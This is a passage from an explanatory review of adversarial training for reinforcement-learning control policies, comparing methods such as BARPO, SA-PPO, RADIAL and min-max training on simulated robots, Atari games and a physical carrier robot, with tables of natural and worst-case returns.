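Suppose training starts from always B. Without an adversary, the return can rise throughout training. The agent first learns to take A in state 2, which raises the return to 0.22, and then learns to take it in state 1 as well. With the adversary, the first of these changes lowers the return. As soon as the agent takes A more often in state 2 than in state 1, the adversary swaps the two observations, and the agent takes A more often in state 1 instead. The agent could raise the probability of A equally in both states, so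 that swapping the observations has no effect. But the return then falls to about −0.94, when A has a probability of roughly 0.35, before it starts to rise. Every small step away from always B lowers the objective, so training stops there.

About a third of starting policies end at this poor solution. The example proves that the adversary can create a trap even when the two objectives have the same optimum, but it doesn't establish that such traps limit the robots' performance. The study's pictures of landscapes are illustrations, so the evidence for the robots is indirect. It comes from changing the adversary and seeing whether the policies improve.

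### Training against a different adversary

The team's remedy is BARPO, short for bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation. Its adversary looks for the false observation that most changes what the policy does, whether or not the change lowers the return. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action probabilities at the true state s and at the false state s′:

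D = Σ π(a | s) · ln [ π(a | s) / π(a | s′) ]

The sum runs over the actions. Suppose a policy goes left with probability 0.9 at the true state and 0.5 at the false one, and otherwise goes right. Then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If the probabilities are the same at both states, D is zero.

The policy still maximises its return under the adversary, but this adversary never does more damage than the strongest one, so the valleys are shallower. In the intrinsic model, the best policy stays the same because no permitted observation changes its actions.

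In the two-state problem, the new adversary swaps the observations whenever the policy treats the two states differently, even if the swap helps the agent. If an agent that always takes B starts to take A in state 1, the swap makes it take A in state 2 instead, where A is rewarded. This raises the objective, so training can move away from the poor solution.

On the robots, each training iteration works as follows:

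1. Run the current policy for 2,048 steps without interference.
2. Estimate how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average.
3. For each observation, take ten small, slightly random steps towards the shift, within ε, that most changes the action probabilities.
4. Compute PPO's loss (the quantity that training reduces) at the true observations and again at the shifted ones.
5. Update the policy to reduce the first loss plus κ times the second, where κ is 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

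The budget ε grows from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training. The whole procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary PPO. In the min-max version, step 3 searches for the shift that most worsens PPO's objective at that observation. This approximates the strongest adversary, which would plan its interference over the whole episode.

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using the KL divergence. They prove that when an adversary follows the gradient towards lower returns, the damage it does is at least roughly proportional to the divergence it causes. The theorem doesn't cover an adversary that only tries to increase the divergence, and in the two-state problem such an adversary sometimes helps the agent.

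The next table gives the natural return followed by the worst return under six attacks. SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO are earlier methods that add a robustness term to PPO's ordinary training.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Min-max | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
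| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO had the best worst-case return on all four robots. Its natural return was 20 percent above PPO's on Hopper and 2 percent above on Walker2d, but 4 percent below on HalfCheetah and 7 percent below on Ant. On Humanoid it earned 6,615, which is 27 percent more than PPO.

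### How much of the loss was avoidable

BARPO beat min-max training on both measures on every robot. This is the best evidence that the lost reward came from optimisation, and it doesn't depend on the intrinsic model. Min-max training is meant to find the policy with the highest worst-case return. If another policy has both a higher worst-case return and a higher natural return, min-max training failed to find the most robust policy, and the natural return it lost wasn't necessary for robustness.

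On Ant, min-max training had a natural return 3,672 points lower than PPO's. BARPO recovered 3,315 of those points, or 90 percent, and it recovered 94 percent of the loss on HalfCheetah. SA-PPO came within 14 points of PPO's natural return on Ant and still did better than min-max training under attack. Some of the apparent gain in robustness could disappear against a stronger attack.

On Ant, BARPO earned 2,825 under its worst attack, more than the 1,709 that the min-max policy earned with no attack. Relative degradation would hide this, because it ranks the min-max policy first, at −0.034 compared with −0.438 for BARPO and −0.539 for SA-PPO.

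BARPO changes the adversary used in plain min-max training and adds PPO's ordinary loss. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max with ordinary loss | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| KL adversary only | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |

Changing only the adversary improved both returns on all four robots, as the explanation based on traps predicts, but the natural return was still 28 percent below PPO's on HalfCheetah and 32 percent below on Ant. Adding the ordinary loss while keeping the min-max adversary raised the natural return on those two robots almost exactly to PPO's level. However, the worst-case return barely improved on HalfCheetah and fell on Ant. BARPO therefore gets most of its robustness on these robots from the new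 adversary and much of its natural return from ordinary training.

Another method from the same group makes the role of the adversary less clear. CAR-PPO, which Li and colleagues describe in their paper on infinity measurement error, uses an adversary that worsens PPO's objective, as the min-max version does, but it also adds PPO's ordinary loss and gives more weight to the observations with the largest losses. It earned 3,711 / 1,652 on Hopper, 4,755 / 4,303 on Walker2d, 5,053 / 4,860 on HalfCheetah and 5,029 / 3,099 on Ant. All eight figures are higher than BARPO's, although its natural return on Ant is only 5 points higher. The ICLR study does not include CAR-PPO in its tables, but the comparison is reasonable because the two papers report nearly identical results for PPO and the older methods.

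If a harsh adversary were the main obstacle, CAR-PPO should have done worse than BARPO. The weighting may help the search get past the traps, or tuning may explain much of the result. Three values of the setting that controls the weighting were tried on Walker2d, and the worst-case return was 1,098 at 10, 4,303 at 100 and 1,362 at 1,000. The natural return also peaked at 100, the value used for the reported result. Such a sharp peak could mean that the method is sensitive to this setting or that the training run was lucky.

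### The trade-off that remains

The weight κ in BARPO works much like the weight between natural and worst-case return at the river. A higher κ gives more importance to the shifted observations.

| κ | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,133 / 749 | 5,596 / 439 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,557 / 1,413 |
| 1 | 3,843 / 3,436 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

With κ at 0.1, BARPO earned higher natural and worst-case returns than ordinary PPO training on both robots, so it gained some robustness without losing natural return. Above 0.1, every gain in worst-case return came with a lower natural return, but the amount lost per point gained varied widely. On HalfCheetah, raising κ from 0.1 to 0.3 added 2,432 points to the worst-case return and lowered the natural return by 296, while raising it from 0.3 to 1 added only 255 points and lowered the natural return by 994.

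This could be a real limit of the task, or BARPO could also be getting stuck at a suboptimal policy. CAR-PPO's result on HalfCheetah supports the second explanation, because its worst-case return is higher than that of any of the three BARPO policies and its natural return matches PPO's. On Ant, no method in either paper combined a worst-case return above 2,500 with a natural return as high as PPO's. The highest possible returns on these robots are unknown, so these experiments can't establish whether one policy is best on both measures.

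Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation in the results. PPO's natural return on Ant has a standard deviation of 1,308 over 50 episodes, so its average has a standard error of about 185 points. BARPO's deficit there is 357 points. On HalfCheetah under the worst attack, BARPO's return averages 3,181 with a standard deviation of 1,593.

These figures come from repeated episodes of one policy per method. The team trained 17 policies with each method, chose the median policy based on natural return and return under the four attacks that need less compute, then tested it against the two learned adversaries. The published spreads therefore leave out differences between training runs, which could be large enough to change the order of methods whose averages are only a few percent apart.

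## The case that robustness can be free or raise ordinary reward

Some researchers argue that adversarial training can leave the natural return unchanged or even raise it. A gain is possible when standard training stops short of the best policy, because an adversary could then improve the search by giving the agent more varied experience, including difficult situations it would rarely reach by itself. The adversary can also make the policy smoother, so that similar observations lead to similar actions.

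The river example can show how harder experience helps. If the agent is clumsy at first and keeps falling off the bridge without being pushed, ordinary training settles on the detour, which returns 2. An adversary that sometimes controls the agent learns from the same falls that the bridge is the worse route, and sends the agent there. After enough forced crossings, the agent stops falling and learns that the bridge returns 6. The adversary's interference, though intended to lower the return, raises the natural return by 4 points.

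### Pushing robots while they learn

Pinto and colleagues made this claim in 2017 for simulated robots that an adversary pushed during training. They compared their method with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far each update can move the policy. Besides Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, they used InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole, and Swimmer, a three-link robot in a viscous fluid.

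The adversary learned to push in ways that a random disturbance rarely would. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the pole would fall unless the cart sped up more. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could slow down. Pinto and colleagues compare this to hard-example mining, in which a model trains mostly on the cases it gets wrong.

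The table gives the natural return of the best policy that each method produced.

| Task | TRPO | With adversary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | −0.7% |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8.0% |

Averaged over all 50 policies per task, the adversarially trained robots did better on all four harder tasks. On Hopper and Swimmer the average rose even though the best policy was slightly worse, so the gain must have come from the weaker training runs. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of ordinary runs on Walker2d produce a stable walk. A designer who can train only one policy would benefit a good deal from fewer failures, but one who trains 50 and keeps the best would gain little or nothing on Hopper and Swimmer.

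Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but the adversarial algorithm allows several policy updates per iteration, so its policies may also have received more training.

### Taking over some of the robot's actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, gave the adversary some control over the robot's commands. They tried two designs, in which α sets the adversary's share of control. In the probabilistic design, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α, which resembles a sudden shove. The noisy design mixes the two actions at every step, as Zouitine and colleagues' test suite does, which resembles a steady force such as extra weight. If α is 0.1 and the policy commands a torque of 0.5 while the adversary commands −1, the probabilistic design applies −1 in about one step in ten,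 and the noisy design applies 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 at every step.

Tessler and colleagues proved that the probabilistic design is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set, which tends to make policies over-cautious. Yet even without perturbations, their plots show both designs earning more reward on most MuJoCo tasks than ordinary training with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns one fixed action for each state. The main exception was InvertedPendulum, where the probabilistic design did worse than DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary was too strong for a balancing task, or that settings tuned on Hopper didn't suit the pendulum.

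They also tested where the gains came from by collecting training data without the adversary's interference while still optimising the robust objective. The noisy design kept most of its gain, which suggests that the objective was improving the policy, perhaps by smoothing it. The probabilistic design needed both the objective and the interference. Even without the random exploration noise that DDPG normally relies on, it also beat ordinary DDPG, so the adversary seems to have supplied useful exploration.

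The comparison was less even on Hopper, where Tessler and colleagues tried up to 60 combinations of settings for each robust design. Ordinary DDPG has no adversary to tune, so it had fewer chances to produce a good result. This matters less for the other robots, which were trained with the Hopper settings.

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, also claimed that attacking a policy's actions during training sometimes improved its performance when it was not under attack. Their task was Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land using a main engine and side thrusters. At every step of training, an adversary altered the two commands that controlled them. One version of the adversary concentrated the change on a single command, and the other spread it over both. The table shows average rewards on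 a scale where a landing with the engines off earns 2.5 to 3 and a crash less than 1.

| Attack | Standard, no attack | Robust, no attack | Standard, attacked | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One command | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.74 | 2.39 |
| Both commands | 2.21 | 1.74 | 0.60 | 2.00 |

These averages don't support the claim. Without an attack, one robust policy tied with the standard one and the other earned 21 percent less. The tie is still a good result, since that policy became robust to the attack without losing average reward, and its rewards varied less from landing to landing.

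Both robust policies did better under attack than without it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the perturbations led the policy to explore more and find better trajectories. If so, the return without an attack should have risen too. A simpler explanation is that the policies trained only with perturbations, so they learned to land a craft whose commands were always slightly wrong.

### SA-PPO

SA-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids that problem by collecting its experience without interference from the adversary. It uses the adversary only in a penalty for policies that change their behaviour when the observation changes slightly.

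SA-PPO trains in nearly the same way as BARPO, with an ε that grows during training. For each true observation, both methods search for the false observation that most changes the action probabilities. BARPO then trains the policy to earn reward at the false observation, whereas SA-PPO only trains it to act there as it would at the true one, by adding κ times the KL divergence to PPO's ordinary loss.

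A robot's policy usually outputs an average torque μ for each joint and draws the actual torque from a bell curve with standard deviation σ around it. If σ is the same for all observations, the divergence between the true observation s and the false one s′ is

D = ½ Σ (μ(s′) − μ(s))² / σ²

where the sum runs over the joints. With σ at 0.3, a false observation that shifts one torque by 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.5, but a shift of 0.03 gives only 0.005. The penalty therefore restrains abrupt changes and leaves the policy almost free to make gradual ones. This helps to explain how a robot can become more robust without losing much reward.

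Shen and colleagues independently proposed the same penalty in 2020 to make policies smoother. Smoothness could raise the natural return because a network trained on limited experience may behave erratically between the states it has visited. If the penalty makes the agent act similarly in neighbouring states, what it learns in one state carries over to the others.

Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment at least 15 times and found that their methods consistently improved on the baseline in some tasks, such as Humanoid. The repetition makes luck an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the baseline's settings were poorly chosen.

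### RADIAL

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) introduced RADIAL, which replaces the search for a false observation with a calculation. It computes limits that the network's outputs can't exceed for any false observation within the budget ε. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, and the adversary can set x anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and y anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The neuron's output must lie between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits on the final output.

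With PPO, training proceeds as follows:

1. Run the policy without interference and estimate how much better or worse than average each action was.
2. Compute the lowest and highest average torque that any permitted false observation could produce.
3. If an action was better than average, assume the torque within these limits that makes the action least likely. If it was worse than average, assume the one that makes it most likely.
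4. Compute PPO's loss under these assumptions, combine it with the ordinary loss and update the network.

Suppose the robot applied a torque of 0.4 and the limits on the average are 0.1 and 0.5. RADIAL computes the loss with an average of 0.1, the value farthest from 0.4, if the action was good, and with 0.4 itself if it was bad. The result is an upper limit on the loss under any permitted attack.

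That limit can be too pessimistic. Two neurons may reach their highest values at very different observations, so the computed range can include outputs that no real observation produces. The policy then gives up reward to protect itself against impossible attacks, as the delivery robot did when it planned for wind blowing in two directions at once.

For video games, RADIAL uses the range within which an attack could move the estimated return of each action. If the estimate for "left" must lie between 9 and 11 and the estimate for "right" between 4 and 6, no permitted attack can change the choice. If the range for "right" extended to 10, an attack might succeed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) builds on a version of RADIAL that penalises such overlaps, because that version worked better than minimising the upper limit on the loss.

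### An adversary that runs away

In *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training* (Tang, Tan and Harada, 2020), a simulated four-legged robot had to chase an adversary that learned to escape. The adversary made the task harder without corrupting anything. It was a floating dot with a top speed of 2 metres per second, slightly slower than the robot.

Training ran for three generations. In the first, the robot chased motionless targets placed in a zigzag. The team then trained eight targets to escape the robot, kept four for testing and added the other four to the robot's opponents. They repeated this before the third generation. The targets learned to circle, to flee at full speed, and to wait for the robot and then dodge so that it ran past. The robot's reward dropped sharply whenever new opponents arrived and then recovered.

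For comparison, the team trained robots on motionless targets placed in a cone ahead of the robot, in a full circle around it or in a zigzag. The table gives each robot's reward in each setting, relative to that of the robot trained there, and last the share of the test set's escaping targets it caught.

| Training | Cone | Circle | Zigzag | Unseen targets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 30% |
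| Circle | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 13% |
| Zigzag | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 16% |
| Single adversary | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 51% |
| Several adversaries | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 98% |

The three settings with motionless targets come closest to measuring natural return. In these, the policy trained against several adversaries scored 15 percent higher than the cone specialist, about the same as the circle specialist and 4 percent lower than the zigzag specialist. Its average score across these settings and the escaping targets was 1.03.

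Variety among the opponents mattered more than having an opponent. Training against a single adversary averaged only 0.77, worse than training on motionless targets in a circle or a zigzag. That adversary mostly dodged sideways, and the robot learned to counter it by running fast. When Tang and colleagues moved a target along winding curves, this robot was slightly faster than the one trained on several adversaries (2.45 metres per second compared with 2.40), but it turned poorly and caught 65 percent of the targets instead of 97 percent.

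In the chase, the target's reward was its distance from the robot, not the negative of the robot's reward as in the min-max problem in earlier sections. When the team tried the negative, the target learned to run into the robot. The robot earned positive rewards at best and negative ones when it struggled, and ending episodes early changed the total rewards in ways unrelated to escaping.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the team appears to have trained one robot per method, and the paper doesn't give the training length of the robots that chased motionless targets. The adversarially trained robot had 4,000 rounds of training, the first 1,000 on the zigzag.

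### How the choice of test changes the ranking

A method can seem to add robustness without lowering ordinary reward if the standard policy was weak, because of poor settings or an unlucky run, or if the robust policy faced only weak attacks. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) investigated the second possibility. Many attacks use a neural network that learns to defeat a particular policy, and its strength depends on settings such as the learning rate. The paper found that the settings that produced the strongest attackers against one training method rarely did so against another. It used 2,328 attackers per policy, compared with about 30 to 200 in earlier studies.

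They retrained five existing methods and compared them with their own, Advis. SA-ATLA, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, and PA-ATLA both train a second network as the attacker. Advis instead estimates the return under attack from episodes that the policy has already completed without interference. It uses RADIAL's limits to work out how likely each action would have been under attack, then reweights the episode by

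w = Π π_attacked(a | s) / π(a | s)

where the product runs over the steps. If an attack would halve the probability of two actions and leave the rest unchanged, the episode counts a quarter as much. Training then adds a term based on the estimated return under attack, such as a penalty for how far it falls below the natural return.

The table shows each method's natural return, followed by its return against the strongest attacker.

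| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-PPO | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

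No method had both the highest natural return and the highest worst-case return on any robot. WocaR-PPO had the highest natural return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but the lowest worst-case return on both. Advis had the highest worst-case return on every robot, but on Hopper its natural return was the lowest of the six methods, 27 percent below SA-PPO's.

A less thorough test could have made PA-ATLA seem robust on Walker2d with little loss of ordinary reward. Its natural return was 5,781, and the strongest attacker that directly chose the false observations reduced it only to 4,701. A different attacker, which first learned to estimate how good each action was, reduced it to 1,624. On Hopper, SA-ATLA beat SA-PPO 1,452 to 1,129 under the first kind of attack but lost 869 to 1,363 under the second.

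Which policy looks best also depends on the summary statistic. In one comparison of five policies, the mean and median return over 432 attackers both favoured a policy that failed catastrophically against some of them. Andam and colleagues therefore also report conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen share of the strongest attackers. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-PPO when this share was 2 percent or less (at most about 47 attackers), and SA-PPO did better when it was larger. A designer who expects ordinary attackers might prefer SA-PPO, whose natural return was also about 1,500 points higher.

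Rankings can also change between studies. In the ICLR comparison, the order of robustness on HalfCheetah was WocaR-PPO, SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO, and Andam and colleagues found the reverse. The attacks can't explain all of this, because the team also rewrote the training code, retuned the methods and removed an SA-PPO penalty that earlier versions of other methods had included. SA-PPO's worst-case return was 3,796 in the new study, up from 1,443, even though it faced more attackers.

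The team also found an error in SA-PPO's original code, which several later projects had copied. The search for a damaging false observation starts from the true one, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to start moving. The error made this noise tiny early in training, when ε was still small. Policies trained with that version of the search may have received a weaker penalty than the method calls for, which could have made the loss of reward from robustness look smaller.

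Andam and colleagues' own results have similar weaknesses. They trained only three seeds per method and searched at least 90 combinations of settings for Advis, compared with at most 72 for SA-PPO. Their main comparison also leaves out ordinary PPO, so it can't show whether any of these methods raised the natural return.

### Which gains hold up

Pinto and colleagues' gain comes from the most training runs, but it may depend on the base algorithm, because more reliable training helps less when the ordinary algorithm is already reliable. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) confirmed on HalfCheetah that Pinto and colleagues' method makes policies more robust to changed conditions, which is a separate claim from a higher natural return. In Zouitine and colleagues' tests on varied physics, however, the method scored lower on average than the newer TD3 algorithm.

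For SA-PPO, the evidence for a small loss of reward is stronger than the evidence for a gain. In the ICLR comparison, its natural return was within 15 percent of PPO's on all four robots, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and differences of this size could be due to chance. Its robustness varies by robot. Against Andam and colleagues' strongest attackers, SA-PPO kept 77 percent of its natural return on HalfCheetah but only 7 percent on Walker2d.

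RADIAL does seem to lower natural return on Walker2d, where it scored about half as much as SA-PPO in both studies. On Hopper, the two methods' natural returns were within 8 percent of each other in both studies.

An adversarially trained policy can also keep its natural return but do worse under conditions that the adversary never produced. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested policies that act on images, including some trained with versions of SA-PPO's penalty and RADIAL built for such tasks. When the images changed in brightness, contrast or rotation, the standard policies held up better than the adversarially trained ones.

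## The case that the exchange is a net loss on robots

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, argue that physical robots work better with ordinary training, even though it leaves them open to attack. Their controllers learn from demonstrations instead of reward, by training a network to reproduce the correct command for each recorded sensor reading. Since there was no reward to measure, the team measured accuracy (the share of readings for which the network picks the right command) and then tested the networks on a robot.

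Accuracy can be a poor guide to how a robot behaves, because it doesn't show when the errors occur. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions on a trip and gets 20 wrong, an accuracy of 98 percent. If the errors come one at a time, a correct command replaces each wrong one within a fraction of a second. If all 20 come while the robot is passing through a doorway, it hits the frame. So a robot whose accuracy drops from 100 to 98 percent could drive almost as well as before, or fail on every trip that includes a doorway.

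### Safety-domain training and three kinds of error

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the recorded examples, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network's output f(x) gets further from the correct command y. Lechner and colleagues add a second term and call the result safety-domain training:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · (1/k) Σ max over x in Dⱼ of ℓ(zⱼ, f(x))

The first sum runs over the n examples and the second over k regions. Each region Dⱼ is a set of possible sensor readings that the designer labels zⱼ. For example, one region might contain every reading with an object right in front of the robot, labelled "don't drive forward". The second term averages the worst loss in each region, and λ sets its weight. Plain adversarial training is the special case in which each region contains everything within ε of one training example, the label is that example's command,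 and the first term is absent.

The trainer can use gradient steps to search for the worst loss in a region, or use RADIAL's interval calculation to compute an upper bound on it.

The team distinguishes three kinds of error, using a threshold η above which a loss counts as an error.

| Error | Definition | Example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The loss exceeds η at one reading but not at any other reading within ε of it | A single wrong command while driving straight |
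| Systematic | The loss exceeds η at every reading | Steering too far left all the time |
| Conditional | The average loss exceeds η in one region and stays below η outside it | Steering badly only in narrow passages |

Lechner and colleagues treat transient and systematic errors as extreme cases of conditional errors. The region where the error occurs is a single point for a transient error and includes everything for a systematic one.

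### The theorem

Their main theorem concerns a network whose worst loss in every region is at most some limit δ. On data from the real world,

average loss inside the regions ≤ average loss outside the regions

The proof takes two steps:

1. Inside a region, the loss at any reading is no greater than the worst loss there, which is at most δ. The average inside is therefore at most δ.
2. The average loss on the training examples is at least δ, by assumption, and the network does no better on new data than on its training data. The average outside is therefore at least δ.

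The theorem also assumes that no training example inside a region contradicts the region's label.

The conclusion follows mostly from the assumption in step 2, which Lechner and colleagues justify as ruling out tasks that are trivial to learn. They state the assumption for the total loss, including the λ term, but the proof works only if the ordinary average alone is at least δ. If δ is 0.06, the ordinary average is 0.02 and the λ term adds 0.05, the total of 0.07 meets the stated assumption, but step 2 fails because the ordinary average is below δ.

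Even where the theorem holds, it compares a network's behaviour inside the regions with the same network's behaviour outside them. A safety-trained network could perform better than a standard one in both and still satisfy the inequality, so the theorem doesn't prove that the training made anything worse.

A second argument does compare the two networks. It assumes that training on one reading has no effect on readings more than a distance K away, and that retraining by itself introduces no new errors. Any new error must then lie outside the regions but within K of one of them. (The paper prints this inequality backwards, but the text makes the meaning clear.) For a robot that must not drive into obstacles, the new errors should appear when objects are fairly close but not close enough to require a stop, which is when the robot has to steer most carefully.

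### The carrier robot

Lechner and colleagues tested this on a four-wheeled robot with a camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with a laser. A person switches the robot on and off with hand gestures. While it is on, it follows the person from about one metre away.

One network recognises the gestures by sorting images into three classes: enable, disable and idle. The team took ResNet50, an image classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs, and adjusted its last few layers on 1,825 images. The adversary could change each pixel by up to ε steps on the 256-step colour scale, with ε at 0 (ordinary training), 1 or 2.

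The other network steers the robot, using 541 LiDAR distances to pick one of seven commands, such as "forward" or "backward left". The team trained it on 2,705 scans and used the interval calculation to enforce safety regions at three levels of strictness. At level 1, the robot must not drive forward if three neighbouring rays in front of it measure less than 20 centimetres and all the others measure up to 3 metres. At level 2, a single short ray is enough. Level 3 also covers scans in which the other rays measure up to 4 metres.

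The team tested every network in the same seven physical scenarios. For the gesture network, they counted misread gestures that switched the robot on or off, and for the steering network, they counted completed scenarios.

| Network | Strictness | Accuracy on new data, no attack | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | ε = 0 | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | ε = 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
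| Gestures | ε = 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Steering | None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 completed |
| Steering | Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 completed |
| Steering | Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 completed |
| Steering | Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 completed |

Accuracy predicted the robot's behaviour poorly. The gesture network lost 5.6 points of accuracy at ε = 1 without misreading any more gestures, while the steering network lost 7.9 points at level 1 and failed two scenarios that it had completed before.

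The steering errors fit the second argument. The level 1 network failed to drive around boxes and through a narrow hallway, and the level 2 network also failed to pass through a gate. Both networks failed only while driving forward, close to the border of the safety regions. The gesture errors at ε = 2 occurred in all seven scenarios, so Lechner and colleagues classify them as transient.

However, an attack could make the standard steering network choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. No such attack could succeed against the other three networks.

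### How far the robot results go

Some of these networks lost ordinary accuracy without gaining robustness. With ε at 2, the gesture network classified only 32.5 percent of its training images correctly under attack, about what guessing among three equally common classes would achieve. Its loss of ordinary accuracy therefore can't be explained as a tradeoff for robustness. The training had failed, perhaps because the team adjusted only the last few layers.

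The level 3 steering network also failed to learn its training data, reaching only 57.3 percent accuracy, so it may have been too small for the task. The same team tried larger networks in a 2022 follow-up. Level 1 is a fairer test because its network fitted the training data slightly better than the standard network did (99.7 percent compared with 98.8).

But the evidence at level 1 is weak. If two failures were randomly distributed among fourteen runs, seven for each network, both would occur in the level 1 network's runs 23 percent of the time. The difference between seven completed scenarios and none, however, is far too large to be chance.

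A designer could also enforce these regions without retraining the network. A few lines of code could block the forward command whenever three neighbouring rays measure less than 20 centimetres, and the standard network would keep control in all other cases. This wouldn't work for the gestures, because nobody can write a simple rule that describes every slightly altered image of a raised hand.

### Changes that the budget leaves out

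The robot tests measure how much performance drops in ordinary conditions. Adversarially trained policies can also do worse than standard ones when conditions change naturally. Ezgi Korkmaz found this for Atari games in *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* (2021) and *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*. The later paper measures the damage as the share of the score that a change removes, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (total collapse). Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 steps barely affected the standard policy but brought the adversarially trained one close to total collapse.

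The usual perturbation budget doesn't cover such a change, because it limits each pixel's change separately. With a budget of one step, a pixel with a value of 100 can become 99 or 101. This allows speckled patterns that no camera would produce, but not a uniform brightening of 10 steps, which a person would hardly notice. Moving the whole image sideways by one pixel can also exceed the budget, because a pixel at the edge of a white object can change from 0 to 255. A budget of 10 steps would include the brightening, but also every other pattern of changes up to that size, so training would have to make the policy robust to a vast number of images that it will never encounter.

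Natural changes to an image can also lower a policy's score more than optimised attacks do, while looking smaller. In the game JamesBond, an optimised attack removed 45 percent of a standard policy's score, and a change in brightness and contrast removed 91 percent. The image with altered brightness and contrast was closer to the original on a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity (a distance of 0.011, compared with 0.262 for the attack).

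This explains why adversarial training might fail to help against a change in brightness, but not why it would make a policy worse than a standard one. Korkmaz's explanation is based on spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. Optimised attacks mostly add fine, high-frequency detail, while changes in brightness, contrast and perspective affect the low frequencies. A policy trained to resist one kind of change may become more vulnerable to the other. Korkmaz measured the frequencies of the perturbations, not what the policies respond to, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

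The results also depend on the strength of the change. In a separate comparison at fixed strengths, blurring removed 98 percent of the standard policy's score in the game BankHeist but less than 1 percent of the score of a policy trained with a version of SA-PPO's penalty. The brightness and contrast change removed 97 percent of the standard policy's score and 88 percent of the other's. Korkmaz had chosen those strengths by testing standard policies, and that choice may have favoured the adversarially trained ones. Most of the other changes made every policy collapse, so they can't be used to compare the methods.

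### How often attacks would have to happen

Lechner and colleagues evaluated the robots in scenarios without attacks. That is a fair test for robots that will never be attacked, but for others, whether adversarial training is a net loss depends on how often attacks happen.

Let q be the share of episodes in which the policy is under attack. The average return of a policy is then (1 − q) times its natural return plus q times its return under attack. Let C be the natural return that the robust policy gives up, and G the return that it gains under attack. The two policies earn the same on average when

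q = C / (C + G)

On the simulated Ant, the min-max policy's natural return was 3,672 points lower than PPO's (C), and its return under the worst attack was 4,755 points higher (G), so it breaks even with PPO when attacks occur in 44 percent of episodes. BARPO's natural return was only 357 points lower and its return under the worst attack was 5,932 points higher, so it breaks even at 6 percent. A designer who expects attacks in 10 percent of episodes would do better with BARPO than with the standard policy, and worse with min-max training.

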